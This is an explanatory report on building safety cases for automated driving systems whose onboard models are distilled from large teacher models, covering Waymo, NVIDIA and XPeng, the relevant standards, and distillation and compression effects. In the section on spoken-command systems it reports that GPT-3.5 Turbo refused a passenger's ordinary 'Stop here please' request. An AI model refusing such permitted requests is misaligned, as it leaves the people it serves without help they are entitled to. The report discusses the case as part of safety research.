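# Safety cases for self-driving cars trained by large foundation models

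## How a large model teaches the model in the car

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver, within set conditions. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is designed for, including roads, weather and speeds. An ODD might include the streets of one city by day and night but exclude snow and unpaved roads.

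SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Level 2 is driver assistance: the software steers and sets the speed, but the human is still the driver and watches the road, ready to take over at any moment. At Level 4, the ADS drives inside the ODD with no human backup, so it must bring the car to a safe stop itself if a sensor fails or the road floods.

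Companies disagree about whether a Level 2 system can grow into a Level 4 one. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, an August 2026 post by the American robotaxi company Waymo, calls that route a "false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, took the remark to be aimed at Tesla. The Chinese carmaker XPeng, by contrast, presents its VLA 2.0 software as a single architecture for both levels (XPENG, 2026). Uneventful miles at Level 2 are also weak evidence of what the software would have done alone, because they depend on an attentive person as well as the software.

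Before a company removes the human driver, it needs a reason to believe that the car is safe enough. A safety case lays out that reason as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

Much of the difficulty lies in rare events. *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, a 2025 Waymo talk by Vanhoucke, lists a barbecue grill falling off a truck, a toddler loose on the road and a falling skateboarder. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that fixed rules and finite sets of labelled examples cannot cover such variety. This is why the industry is interested in foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the familiar example, and they have some general knowledge of burning cars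 and police hand signals that a driving log may lack.

Such models are too large and slow to drive a car directly. Developers therefore keep the large model, the teacher, in the data centre and train a smaller one, the student, to reproduce its behaviour. Training a student on a teacher's outputs, either instead of recorded data or alongside it, is called distillation.

### Waymo's three teachers

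Waymo (2024) introduced the Waymo Foundation Model as a combination of the company's driving experience and the world knowledge of language and vision-language models. A year later, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* gave the fullest public description of the model, which has three parts.

The sensor fusion encoder handles fast perception. It combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data over time and produces a list of objects, their meanings, and embeddings. Embeddings are long strings of numbers that represent what the network has extracted from the scene in a form its other parts can use.

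A vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and produces text, runs alongside it. Waymo trained the VLM using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and fine-tuned it on driving data. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes around the fire may be physically clear, so an encoder that measures free space would detect no obstacle there. The VLM can add a signal to avoid the area, which prompts the car to take another route or turn round.

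Both feed a world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, produces detailed maps, generates possible trajectories for the car, and supplies signals for checking them. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) also lists text prompts and the vehicle's history among the model's inputs, and written rationales among its outputs.

Waymo's design is a compromise between two older ones. In a pure end-to-end system, a single network turns pixels into steering commands, and engineers have trouble finding out why it produced a particular command. In a modular system, separately built components pass each other simplified descriptions of the scene, and whatever the descriptions omit is lost to the next component. Waymo connects the parts of its model with embeddings, so that training can adjust the whole network at once, but also has the model output explicit objects and road layouts. Other software,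 including the onboard validation layer, can check these explicit outputs. The validation layer is a separate system in the car that examines each planned path before the car drives it.

From this one foundation model Waymo makes three teachers and distils each into a student.

| Role | What the teacher does | What the student does |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Generates safe, comfortable and lawful sequences of driving actions | Drives the car in real time |
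| Simulator | Generates detailed moving worlds, including the sensor data for them | Runs tests and training at very large scale |
| Critic | Analyses driving, and produces training signals and evaluation datasets | Searches driving logs for problems and grades the driving |

Waymo built the driver student to mirror the structure of the foundation model, which it says gets the most out of distillation. The simulator is closed-loop, meaning that other road users react to what the tested car does, unlike in a replayed recording. It can also use a text prompt to generate camera and lidar data for a recorded scene in other weather or at another time of day.

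Distillation is only part of the driver's training. In what Waymo calls its inner loop, the driver also learns through reinforcement learning, practising in simulation and receiving rewards or penalties for its actions. In the outer loop, the critic flags poor driving in logs from the fleet's cars on the road, Waymo generates better alternatives as new training data, the simulator tests the result and the critic checks the fix. Waymo releases the driver only after its safety framework has confirmed "the absence of unreasonable risk", a standard discussed in later sections. Waymo does not specify whether the teacher, the student or both go through the inner loop, which matters because a student that has had its own reinforcement learning may behave in ways that its teacher never did.

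### Why the teachers stay in the data centre

Waymo says it doesn't use the teachers themselves because they are too big to make decisions in real time on a vehicle, or to simulate and evaluate hundreds of millions of miles in the cloud.

According to Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026), the company's driving system makes every real-time driving decision onboard, within milliseconds, on a computer that must survive vibration and desert heat. The computer has two halves, and either can take over if the other has a fault. Waymo's custom chips alone perform more than 1,000 trillion operations a second, and they use part of that capacity to process raw sensor data before planning begins. Waymo also reports that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and judge space poorly on their own.

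Alpamayo 2 Super, the largest driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has 34 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). At the usual two bytes each, the parameters take up 68 gigabytes of memory. The model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), reports a peak of about 76 gigabytes on a data-centre processor. DRIVE AGX Thor, the computer NVIDIA sells for cars, has 64 gigabytes, according to the company's *LLM Info* (2026).

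Memory is an easier obstacle than speed, since storing each parameter in half a byte would cut the 68 gigabytes to 17. In NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), a far smaller model of 2 billion parameters needs 160 to 190 milliseconds on Thor to turn a camera image into a planned path, even after optimisation. A car at 100 km/h covers about five metres in that time.

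These limits ease as chips improve. NVIDIA also reports that Alpamayo 1, which it now offers as a teacher model, ran in a vehicle during urban road tests with a latency of 99 milliseconds. XPeng said in a 2025 press release carried by AAP, *XPENG Unveils AI Tech Tree Strategy Upgrade to Reshape Future Mobility*, that its own chip could run models of 30 billion parameters in the car. A model used as a teacher one year may fit into a car a few years later, though by then the developer will probably have a larger teacher.

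The simulator and the critic don't have to fit in a car, so the obstacle is the cost of running them. Waymo's critic evaluates millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles. At that volume, a small saving per mile determines whether the test can be run.

A developer could train the small model directly, but Waymo says that students improve faster with scale if it first trains a large teacher and then distils it. It published no figures with that statement. Vanhoucke reports that the performance of Waymo's models grows with their size, the amount of data, and the computation they use while driving. If performance depends on that computation, a student on a car's computer starts at a disadvantage that distillation has to make up for.

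Size is also a poor guide to driving quality when the training differs. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents an open model with 68 million parameters that trained for less than a day on one eight-processor machine. It outscored Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, each nearly 150 times its size, in NVIDIA's own simulator, AlpaSim. In NVIDIA's own results, the AlpaSim score rose from 0.73 for Alpamayo 1 to 1.37 for Alpamayo 1.5, although both have 10 billion parameters. Alpamayo 2 Super is more than three times as large and scored 1.50, with error margins that overlap those of 1.5. Its average error in predicting paths on difficult recorded scenes was only half a centimetre lower, at 0.911 metres compared with 0.916.

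### How far the practice has spread

NVIDIA announced the Alpamayo family of models in January 2026 and released the weights (trained parameters) of Alpamayo 2 Super in August. It describes the models as "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes". Alpamayo 2 Super takes video from several cameras, the car's recent motion and an optional text instruction, and produces a short written explanation of what to do and why. A second, smaller network turns the model's internal representation into a path of 64 points over the next 6.4 seconds.

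NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes two ways for a carmaker to use such a teacher. The student learns to match either the teacher's answers (output supervision) or its internal representations (feature supervision). The same model can grade the student afterwards. NVIDIA markets it as a policy teacher, evaluation critic and source of training labels, which is close to Waymo's design, although NVIDIA's simulator is a separate product. Under the licence, carmakers can sell cars with the distilled models and need no further permission.

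The licence does not cover everything used to train the teacher. Alpamayo 2 Super was trained on roughly 115,000 hours of driving video that NVIDIA keeps private, and KE:SAI notes that for Alpamayo 1 the company released neither the data nor the training recipe. A carmaker that distils from Alpamayo therefore cannot inspect the origins of the behaviour its own model inherits. It can test the student as much as it likes, but it cannot check whether the teacher's training data included, for example, a level crossing in fog.

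Developers had downloaded Alpamayo models more than 600,000 times by August 2026, but Marco Pavone, who directs NVIDIA's autonomous vehicle research, has warned against treating downloads as production use. NVIDIA expected the first production cars with distilled Alpamayo models around the end of 2026 or early 2027. In November it added Alpamayo 2 Edge, the 2-billion-parameter model whose speed on Thor appears above. NVIDIA built this model on a compact backbone, and further training by reinforcement learning in simulation improved its closed-loop driving by 48.9% over the best version without that step.

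In China, XPeng has described a similar pipeline. Its 2025 press release lists large models for the cloud and for the vehicle as separate parts of its research. China EV Home, a trade site, reported a cloud "model factory" that runs from pre-training through reinforcement learning to distillation and deployment, with a new iteration every five days. Tech Edition's *XPENG achieves AI breakthrough in autonomous driving research* (2026) also lists distillation among the company's in-house skills.

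Yet XPeng does not describe its current system this way. In its June 2026 account of VLA 2.0, XPeng attributes the model's skill mainly to human driving. The company trained the model on hundreds of millions of video clips, and the model links video and human commands directly to the vehicle's motion. The same foundation model also serves as XPeng's world model, which learns how scenes unfold. Xianming Liu, who leads the work, described the system similarly in an Electrek interview, *Xpeng spends $500M/year on AI training to beat Tesla FSD* (2026). Neither account mentions a teacher. Given what XPeng has published about its pipeline, the production model may still be a student, but an outsider cannot tell, and a safety case for the car would have to establish whether it is.

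### Which model the safety claim is about

The student model drives the car, so a safety case for a robotaxi has to cover a specific version of the student in a specific car, with its sensors, computer and validation layer, inside a stated ODD. Much of the published evidence is about the teacher. The scores for Alpamayo 2 Super are for a 34-billion-parameter model running on data-centre hardware, and any student that a carmaker distils from it will have its own scores. NVIDIA acknowledges this gap in its model card, where it tells developers to do further testing before deployment, using data from their own use, on single components and on the whole system.

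Wu and colleagues trace how early development choices can lead to failures on the road, and two of their examples show why testing the teacher cannot be enough. If the training data lack accident scenes or extreme weather, the large model may misread them, and a student can inherit the fault. Engineers can also make a model less robust when they shrink it to fit the car by removing parts of it or storing its numbers too coarsely. No test of the teacher would reveal that damage, because it happens after the teacher is complete.

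The same question applies to Waymo's test evidence, because the simulator that runs most of the tests and the critic that grades them are also compact students of larger models. A billion simulated miles support a claim about the driver only to the extent that the simulator and critic have kept the properties that made their teachers trustworthy. A reader of a safety case therefore needs to know which model produced each piece of evidence, and why a result for a teacher should also hold for the student that drives the car.

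## The argument a safety case has to make

A test result alone does not show that a car is safe. Suppose a student model stops at 9,990 of 10,000 simulated red lights. Someone still has to explain why the simulated lights resemble the ones in the city, why the result should hold for the real car, and why ten failures are few enough. A safety case puts that explanation in writing. It consists of claims, which are statements that may turn out true or false; evidence, such as test reports and design reviews; and an argument, which is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claims.

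No single test can show that a car is safe enough for a particular city, so engineers split that claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for a specific piece of evidence to support. They often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has separate symbols for goals, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence. The notation is optional, and a clearly drawn argument can still depend on a false assumption.

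### What counts as unreasonable risk

A safety case's top claim is usually that there is no unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, a car-safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. Risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards.

Nobody can measure that directly. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), an account of Waymo's method, uses two further terms from the standards. An acceptance criterion describes the acceptable level of risk, and a validation target is a value that supports the claim that the car meets the criterion. For example, the criterion might be an injury-crash rate no higher than that of human drivers on the same streets. The target might then be the number of test miles the car would have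 to drive at or below that rate to make the claim believable.

Regulators also use human driving as the baseline. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds this in both UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, and EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, but only the EU text ties the baseline to the system's own operational design domain (ODD). This matters for a robotaxi in a dense city centre, because a national average that includes motorways is a poor basis for comparison.

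An average can also hide that a car crashes less often than human drivers overall but more often near schools. Partly for this reason, Waymo's method uses criteria for single events as well as for overall rates. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen add legal, regulatory and ethical issues to the question of whether a vehicle is safe enough.

### What each standard contributes

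ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a dead sensor, a corrupted memory cell or a software bug. The current edition dates from 2018. ISO lists a working draft to replace part 7, and its catalogue entry for *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* gives 14 October 2026 as the date for a ballot stage. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast that the next edition would not appear before 2027.

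A neural network can cause harm while every chip and line of code works as designed. It may mistake a white lorry for sky because it never learned the difference. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle, and try to reduce the number of unknown dangerous situations. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse.

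UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) is about the safety case itself. It gives a minimum set of topics that a case has to consider and leaves the format and structure to the developer. It also calls for statements of limitations. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083) brings together safe design, verification, validation and work after deployment for Level 4 systems and for Level 3 systems, where a human must take over on request.

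The document closest to the subject of foundation models is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It is the first edition of a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI-Enabled Road Vehicles* lists a United Nations working group paper that proposes a full ISO 8800 standard dated 2029.

It is unclear how ISO/PAS 8800 applies to a teacher model. ISO includes interactions with AI outside the vehicle if that AI can affect the vehicle's safety, even indirectly, which seems to cover a teacher in a data centre. But ISO also says the document gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, and a carmaker could reasonably call a teacher a development tool. The same goes for a learned simulator or a critic.

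### Waymo's method

Favarò and colleagues divide hazards by where they come from. Architectural hazards, such as a blind spot between two sensors, arise from the design of the vehicle. Behavioural hazards, such as passing too close to a cyclist, arise from how the car drives. In-service operational hazards, such as a malicious person getting into the car, arise from the service around it.

For driving behaviour, the 2023 paper then sets up a grid with five dimensions:

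- how severe the harm could be
- whether Waymo's car starts the conflict or responds to one that someone else starts
- whether the skill in question is obeying the rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
- whether the driving system is working fully or in a degraded state
- whether the criterion applies to single events or to overall rates

The grid shows where the testing has gaps. For example, Waymo's collision-avoidance programme tests its automated driver in conflicts that other road users start, and compares it with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of an attentive human. A good result is not evidence about conflicts that Waymo's own car starts, or about driving with a broken sensor. Other methods have to cover those parts of the grid.

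Waymo makes two sub-claims for each method: that its acceptance criterion is reasonable, and that the method provides credible evidence that the driver meets it. To judge credibility, reviewers consider how rigorous the method is and how fully it covers what is relevant. They also ask whether all the criteria together are enough to support the top claim. Favarò and colleagues concede that a well-made argument does not imply a good driving system. Their paper presents the method for building a safety case but does not include the safety case itself.

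Two years later Waymo published the criteria it applies to a release. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) explains that the company uses them before it makes safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas or introduces new vehicles. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria.

| Criterion | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, weak specifications and foreseeable misuse |
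| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much damage it could do |
| Verification and validation | Which requirements have passed their tests, and the risk from those that have not |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that others start, against a benchmark such as NIEON |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each severity, against an adjusted human benchmark |
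| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance in test scenarios and in traffic |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance where serious injury is possible, and how often new scenarios of that kind turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, each graded by its worst plausible result |
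| Risk management | Whether staff review and resolve remaining risks above "very low" on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of the fleet, with the power to suspend service |

The paper gives no numerical targets, so an outsider can see what Waymo measures but not what score it requires. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree on the metrics first.

The reviewers weigh the twelve results qualitatively, without a formula, because Waymo thinks it cannot yet combine such different risks fully numerically. No criterion formally outranks the others, although single events have blocked deployments in the past. This leaves room for good judgement, but it also makes it hard to tell whether the reviewers approved a deployment on principle or for convenience.

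Three tiers of Waymo staff take part in the decision. Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets and makes the decision. Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation, which makes them harder to relax after a disappointing result.

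Approval comes with limits. The board can leave denser fog out of the ODD, release the software to a few cars at a time, cap the fleet's total mileage, and allow more miles in one city than in another. If engineers are unsure whether a release would cause one or three serious crashes per ten million miles, a cap of one million miles keeps the expected number of serious crashes between 0.1 and 0.3. The cap does not reduce an individual passenger's risk per mile.

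The journal version (Favaro, 2026) keeps the twelve criteria and suggests that developers could adapt them to lower levels of automation. None of the twelve is specifically about training data, a teacher model or distillation. Waymo deliberately wrote them so that any company could use them, whatever its technology, but this raises a difficulty for distilled drivers. Reviewers also use road data from earlier releases if it is still relevant to how the new one behaves. A company that distils a new student from a new teacher therefore has to show that the earlier data is still relevant.

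### AMLAS and the machine-learning component

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, starts instead with a single trained component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published the original guide, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, and Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) published a journal account, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. The method's six stages cover the component's role in the wider system, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. Each stage ends with a template argument for the engineers to fill in. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency-braking system for pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence in the full process.

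Paterson and colleagues use a stop-sign detector as an example. Within 80 metres of a sign, it must detect the sign correctly in 95% of video frames. It must also have less than a 1% chance per frame of reporting a sign that isn't there, and it must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. The engineers then translate these requirements into a standard machine-learning score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which must hold across set levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage.

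A requirement of 95% detection per frame is stricter than it looks because the car sees each sign in many frames. If misses were independent, ten in a row would happen about once in ten trillion tries. But a branch that hides the sign in one frame probably hides it in the next, so misses are not independent. Whether the requirement is adequate therefore depends on how misses cluster, and the safety case has to state what it assumes about this.

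In the later stages of the example, the engineers remove irrelevant signs because the images come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain. Heavy rain is too rare in the data, so they add synthetic examples. The verification is independent of the development team and uses separate data that deliberately overrepresents hard cases. When the engineers store the model's numbers less precisely to fit the car's computer, they repeat the verification on that computer. Repeating the verification would also catch some of the damage that compression can do to a student model.

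AMLAS has two limits. First, it takes the safety requirements for the whole vehicle as given, so a flawless AMLAS case can support the wrong requirement. Second, it focuses mainly on supervised learning, in which every training example has a correct label. Detecting a stop sign fits that description, but choosing what to do at a busy junction may not, because several moves may be acceptable. Paterson and colleagues also largely exclude generative models, such as language models. They do cite a medical team that applied AMLAS to reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment, but that team found it a significant challenge to decide what counted as unsafe treatment.

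### A worked example

Suppose a company claims that "Release 12 of the student, in this car and with this validation layer, poses no unreasonable risk in this city within the stated ODD." It could split this claim into six sub-claims. The ratings in the last column are judgements based on the published scope of the standards, Waymo's criteria and AMLAS.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Existing guidance |
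|---|---|---|
| The training data represent the city's roads, weather and road users | Data requirements, counts of rare cases, label checks | Good for the company's own data, poor for the data behind a bought-in teacher |
| The teacher's outputs are safe to learn from | Tests of the teacher within the ODD, review of the outputs used in training | Poor |
| Distillation has kept the behaviour that matters for safety | Comparison of teacher and student on the same scenarios, one type at a time | Poor; the AMLAS retest after compression comes closest |
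| The student drives well enough in tests | Simulation, closed-course and road results against set targets | Good for the tests, weaker for learned simulators and critics |
| The onboard validation layer stops dangerous paths | Deliberate faults and deliberately bad paths | Good for faults, partial for dangers that the layer does not represent |
| Monitoring finds remaining problems early | Field reports, response times, power to suspend service | Good |

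Waymo's example of a burning vehicle with clear lanes around it shows how the sub-claims depend on each other. Suppose the teacher responds properly in 99% of such scenes and the student in 94%. If one scene in 100,000 contains a fire, this difference lowers the student's overall score by one part in two million, too little to notice, so the company has to compare the two models on fires separately.

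The validation layer may not help. If it checks only whether a path is free of obstacles, it will approve a path right beside the flames. Testing the student directly is better, and for common situations it can make the student's origins almost irrelevant. For rare situations, testing provides weaker evidence. Even 300 independent fire scenes without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. To argue for a lower rate, the company has to rely on the claims about the teacher and the distillation, which have the weakest guidance.

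In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) found related gaps in systems where a language model turns a spoken request into a driving command. They separate upstream problems, which arise when an AI laboratory builds a general-purpose model, from downstream ones, which arise when a carmaker puts it into a vehicle. Car-safety engineers expect to trace a component from its data to its tests, but they cannot do this with a model that someone else trained on data from across the web.

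Feakins and colleagues also point to value alignment, meaning that the system's behaviour fits human values and intentions. ISO/PAS 8800 covers it in only a few short sections. The researchers wrote a GSN safety argument for one hazard, delayed steering, and had to mark parts of it as incomplete. These included the safety monitor, because it was unclear how such a monitor would work.

They then tried four models on 30 spoken commands in Talk2Drive, an open-source system. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took up to 105 seconds from speech to command. The models' choices matched a simple keyword rule in 57% to 70% of cases, but these are not accuracy scores because the rule was not always right. The test shows that such failures can happen, but 30 commands are too few to estimate how often.

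The delays are weak evidence of how quickly a distilled driver would respond, because developers build distilled drivers to run fast in the car. Feakins and colleagues do not discuss distillation, but the upstream problem applies fully to a carmaker that trains its student model using another company's teacher model.

### Confirmation bias and the reply to it

People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The best-known example involves a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official Nimrod Review of 2009 found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the dangers behind the fire. The people who produced it assumed from the start that an aircraft with some thirty years of service was safe anyway. The defence company QinetiQ, an independent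 adviser, endorsed the work without checking it properly.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a broader criticism in a 2020 white paper. According to Favarò and colleagues, she argued that companies often assemble safety cases after the design work is over and pick out what looks favourable. Tree diagrams can make this worse because they present each claim as independent of the rest. In the burning vehicle example, reviewers could approve all six sub-claims one by one without noticing that the validation layer cannot detect the situation in which the student is weakest.

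Waymo's reply is to record doubts in the document itself. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason why a claim may be false or why its evidence may not support it. In the example, one defeater might be that all the test fires happened in daylight. Another might be that the student reacts to smoke, and so would miss a battery fire that produces little of it. Waymo's template has one column for limitations and another for counter-arguments, and Favarò and colleagues present both as protection against confirmation bias. But they describe the counter-arguments column as a list of alternatives that Waymo has rejected, with the reasons. Unanswered objections also need a place, and each needs a deadline and a person responsible for it.

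The second part of the reply is independent review. The team that writes Waymo's safety case is separate from the people who run the test methods, who check the text for accuracy. Another reviewer checks it for bias. All of them work for Waymo, so the company also hired TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification firm, for an outside view. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors read its policies, interviewed staff, and confirmed that the safety case programme follows an industry best practice and the assurance standard ISO 15026-2.

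That audit covered how Waymo manages and assesses its safety case. In its announcement, Waymo reported no verdict on whether the evidence for a particular release was strong enough. An outside adviser also approved the Nimrod's safety case, so the value of a review depends on what the reviewer examines. To challenge the claim about burning vehicles, a reviewer would need the scenes the teacher got wrong, the student's results on the same scenes, and the counter-arguments the company rejected.

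## What a student model keeps and loses

Distillation does not guarantee that a student will behave like its teacher. The student may handle common scenes well but rare ones, such as a burning vehicle, badly, or it may copy one of the teacher's faults. Much of the evidence comes from image and language models, and tests on driving models are more recent.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

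Suppose a box falls off the lorry ahead and a planner has to brake, swerve or continue. A log of human driving records only that the driver braked. A teacher model assigns probabilities of 0.70 to braking, 0.25 to swerving and 0.05 to continuing. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, called such probabilities soft targets. A student model learns more from them than from the log, because they also show that swerving was a reasonable second choice and continuing was a bad one.

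A network computes these probabilities from raw scores, known as logits. For action i with logit z_i, the formula is:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it to 2 changes the teacher's probabilities to 0.54 for brake, 0.32 for swerve and 0.14 for continue. The order stays the same, but the less likely actions count for more in training. This helps most when the teacher is very confident. At a temperature of 1, the difference between a one-in-a-million chance and a one-in-a-billion chance has almost no effect on the student, even though it contains information about which mistakes are worse.

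During training, the student's parameters change so as to reduce a loss, a number that measures its error:

Loss = (1 − λ)·CE(y, p_S) + λ·T²·KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

CE, the cross-entropy, compares the student's probabilities p_S with the recorded action y. If the record contains a single action, CE is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave that action. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, p_T, and is zero only if the two are identical. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the record and the teacher. Only the KL term uses the raised temperature. A higher temperature weakens the training signal from the soft targets by a factor of about T², and multiplying by T² restores it.

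Suppose a student assigns probabilities of 0.70 to braking, 0.05 to swerving and 0.25 to continuing. Its cross-entropy with the recorded braking is 0.36, the same as for a perfect copy of the teacher, but its KL term at a temperature of 1 is 0.32 instead of zero. Only the KL term, which uses the teacher's probabilities, penalises the student for giving a higher probability to continuing into the box than to swerving around it.

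Hinton and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. The smaller one made only 74 when it also learned from the large network's soft targets. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test wrong. After the researchers corrected one number, the student's bias against answering "3", it got only 14 wrong.

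The student had evidently learned much about threes from the probabilities its teacher gave to other digits. A student driving model might likewise learn something about a hazard that is missing from its own training data, and still fail to act on what it learned. The researchers could easily fix the digit model because they knew which digit was missing and had a thousand examples to tune the correction on. A carmaker often doesn't know which hazard is missing and doesn't have that many examples.

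### From probabilities to paths

Most driving models produce a path, so the loss has to compare paths. The simplest version takes the average squared distance between the teacher's waypoints τ_T and the student's waypoints τ_S:

Path loss = (1/N)·Σ_i ‖τ_T(i) − τ_S(i)‖²

*RT-VLA* (2026) describes a student that learns from its teacher's waypoints, and also from the teacher's visual features and language outputs.

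Training a student to match a single path causes problems when there are several good ones. If a teacher passes a fallen ladder on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the path with the smallest average squared error goes straight over the ladder. *FPD-Drive* (2026) gives the student several target paths for each scene. This improved the student, although the gains shrank as the number of targets grew. The teacher in that method also sees what happens next in the recorded scene. Without that information, the student cannot reproduce every good decision the teacher makes.

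NVIDIA's Alpamayo models use flow matching, which turns random noise into a path. As *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains, training mixes noise ε with the recorded accelerations and curvatures a to give z_t = (1 − t)ε + ta, where t runs from 0 to 1. The network learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded motion. To distil a teacher model, a developer can replace the recorded motion with the teacher's. Different noise can lead to different paths, so the network can keep the left and right routes separate.

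Some planners write a path as text, and their developers can compare probabilities again, one token (a short piece of text) at a time. Afsharrad, Abedsoltan and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, let the student write its own path and measured how far its probabilities were from the teacher's at each token:

Token loss = (1/|ŷ|)·Σ_n D(p_T(· | ŷ_<n, x) ‖ p_S(· | ŷ_<n, x))

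Here x is the scene, ŷ_<n is what the student has generated before token n, and D is a symmetric divergence related to the KL divergence. Half of the training examples came from the student and half from recorded driving. The student's own examples matter because errors compound. If it puts the first waypoint at 12 metres instead of 1, it has to continue from there, and a student trained only on correct beginnings has not been trained to recover.

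### Students that do not match their teachers

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured how often a student's top answer matched its teacher's, separately from how often it was right. They mostly used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. With a teacher made of five networks, their best training recipe produced a student that agreed with it on 86% of test images.

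Even that figure overstates how much distillation passes from teacher to student, because students of a different teacher often agreed with the five networks nearly as much. Much of the agreement must therefore have come from images that any competent model gets right, and less of it from anything particular to the teacher.

Students failed to match their teachers even when they had the same architecture, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the gap. Stanton and colleagues blame optimisation, because training failed to find a set of parameters that existed and would have matched the teacher perfectly. In one test with identical architectures, the student agreed with its teacher on 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on only 83% after 5,000. But on simple handwritten digits, agreement on test images rose above 99% once the student had enough examples.

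A student that does not match its teacher can be better than it. Some students in these experiments were more accurate than a single-network teacher, which an exact copy could not be. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that, in language models, a student's agreement with its teacher was only weakly linked to its performance. For a safety case, however, a student that improves on its teacher still drives differently, so the teacher's test results do not apply to it.

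### What compression removes

Developers can also shrink a model without a teacher. Pruning sets some of the model's parameters to zero, and quantisation stores parameters less precisely. Developers may apply either step to a distilled student before installing it in the car.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of pruning. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, removing half of the parameters lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 75.9%. Yet accuracy on 170 categories shifted significantly relative to the average. At the 5% threshold the researchers used, chance would produce about 50 such shifts, so most of the 170 are probably real. The 58 they counted for the mildest quantisation may be mostly noise.

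The images on which pruned and full networks disagreed were hard even for the full network, which got only 40% of them right, compared with 77% of all images. When 85 people examined a sample, they found a wrong or inadequate label on 20% of these images and on 9% of the others. Some of what the pruned networks "forgot" was therefore labeling errors. But the images the networks disagreed on also more often showed several objects or required fine distinctions, and a street scene can easily involve both.

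*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) tested 11 compression methods on three language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and found that the models lost proportionally more common knowledge than rare knowledge. Engineers therefore can't assume that compression always damages rare cases most when they decide where to look. The result matches Hooker and colleagues' finding in one respect, since average scores again concealed the changes.

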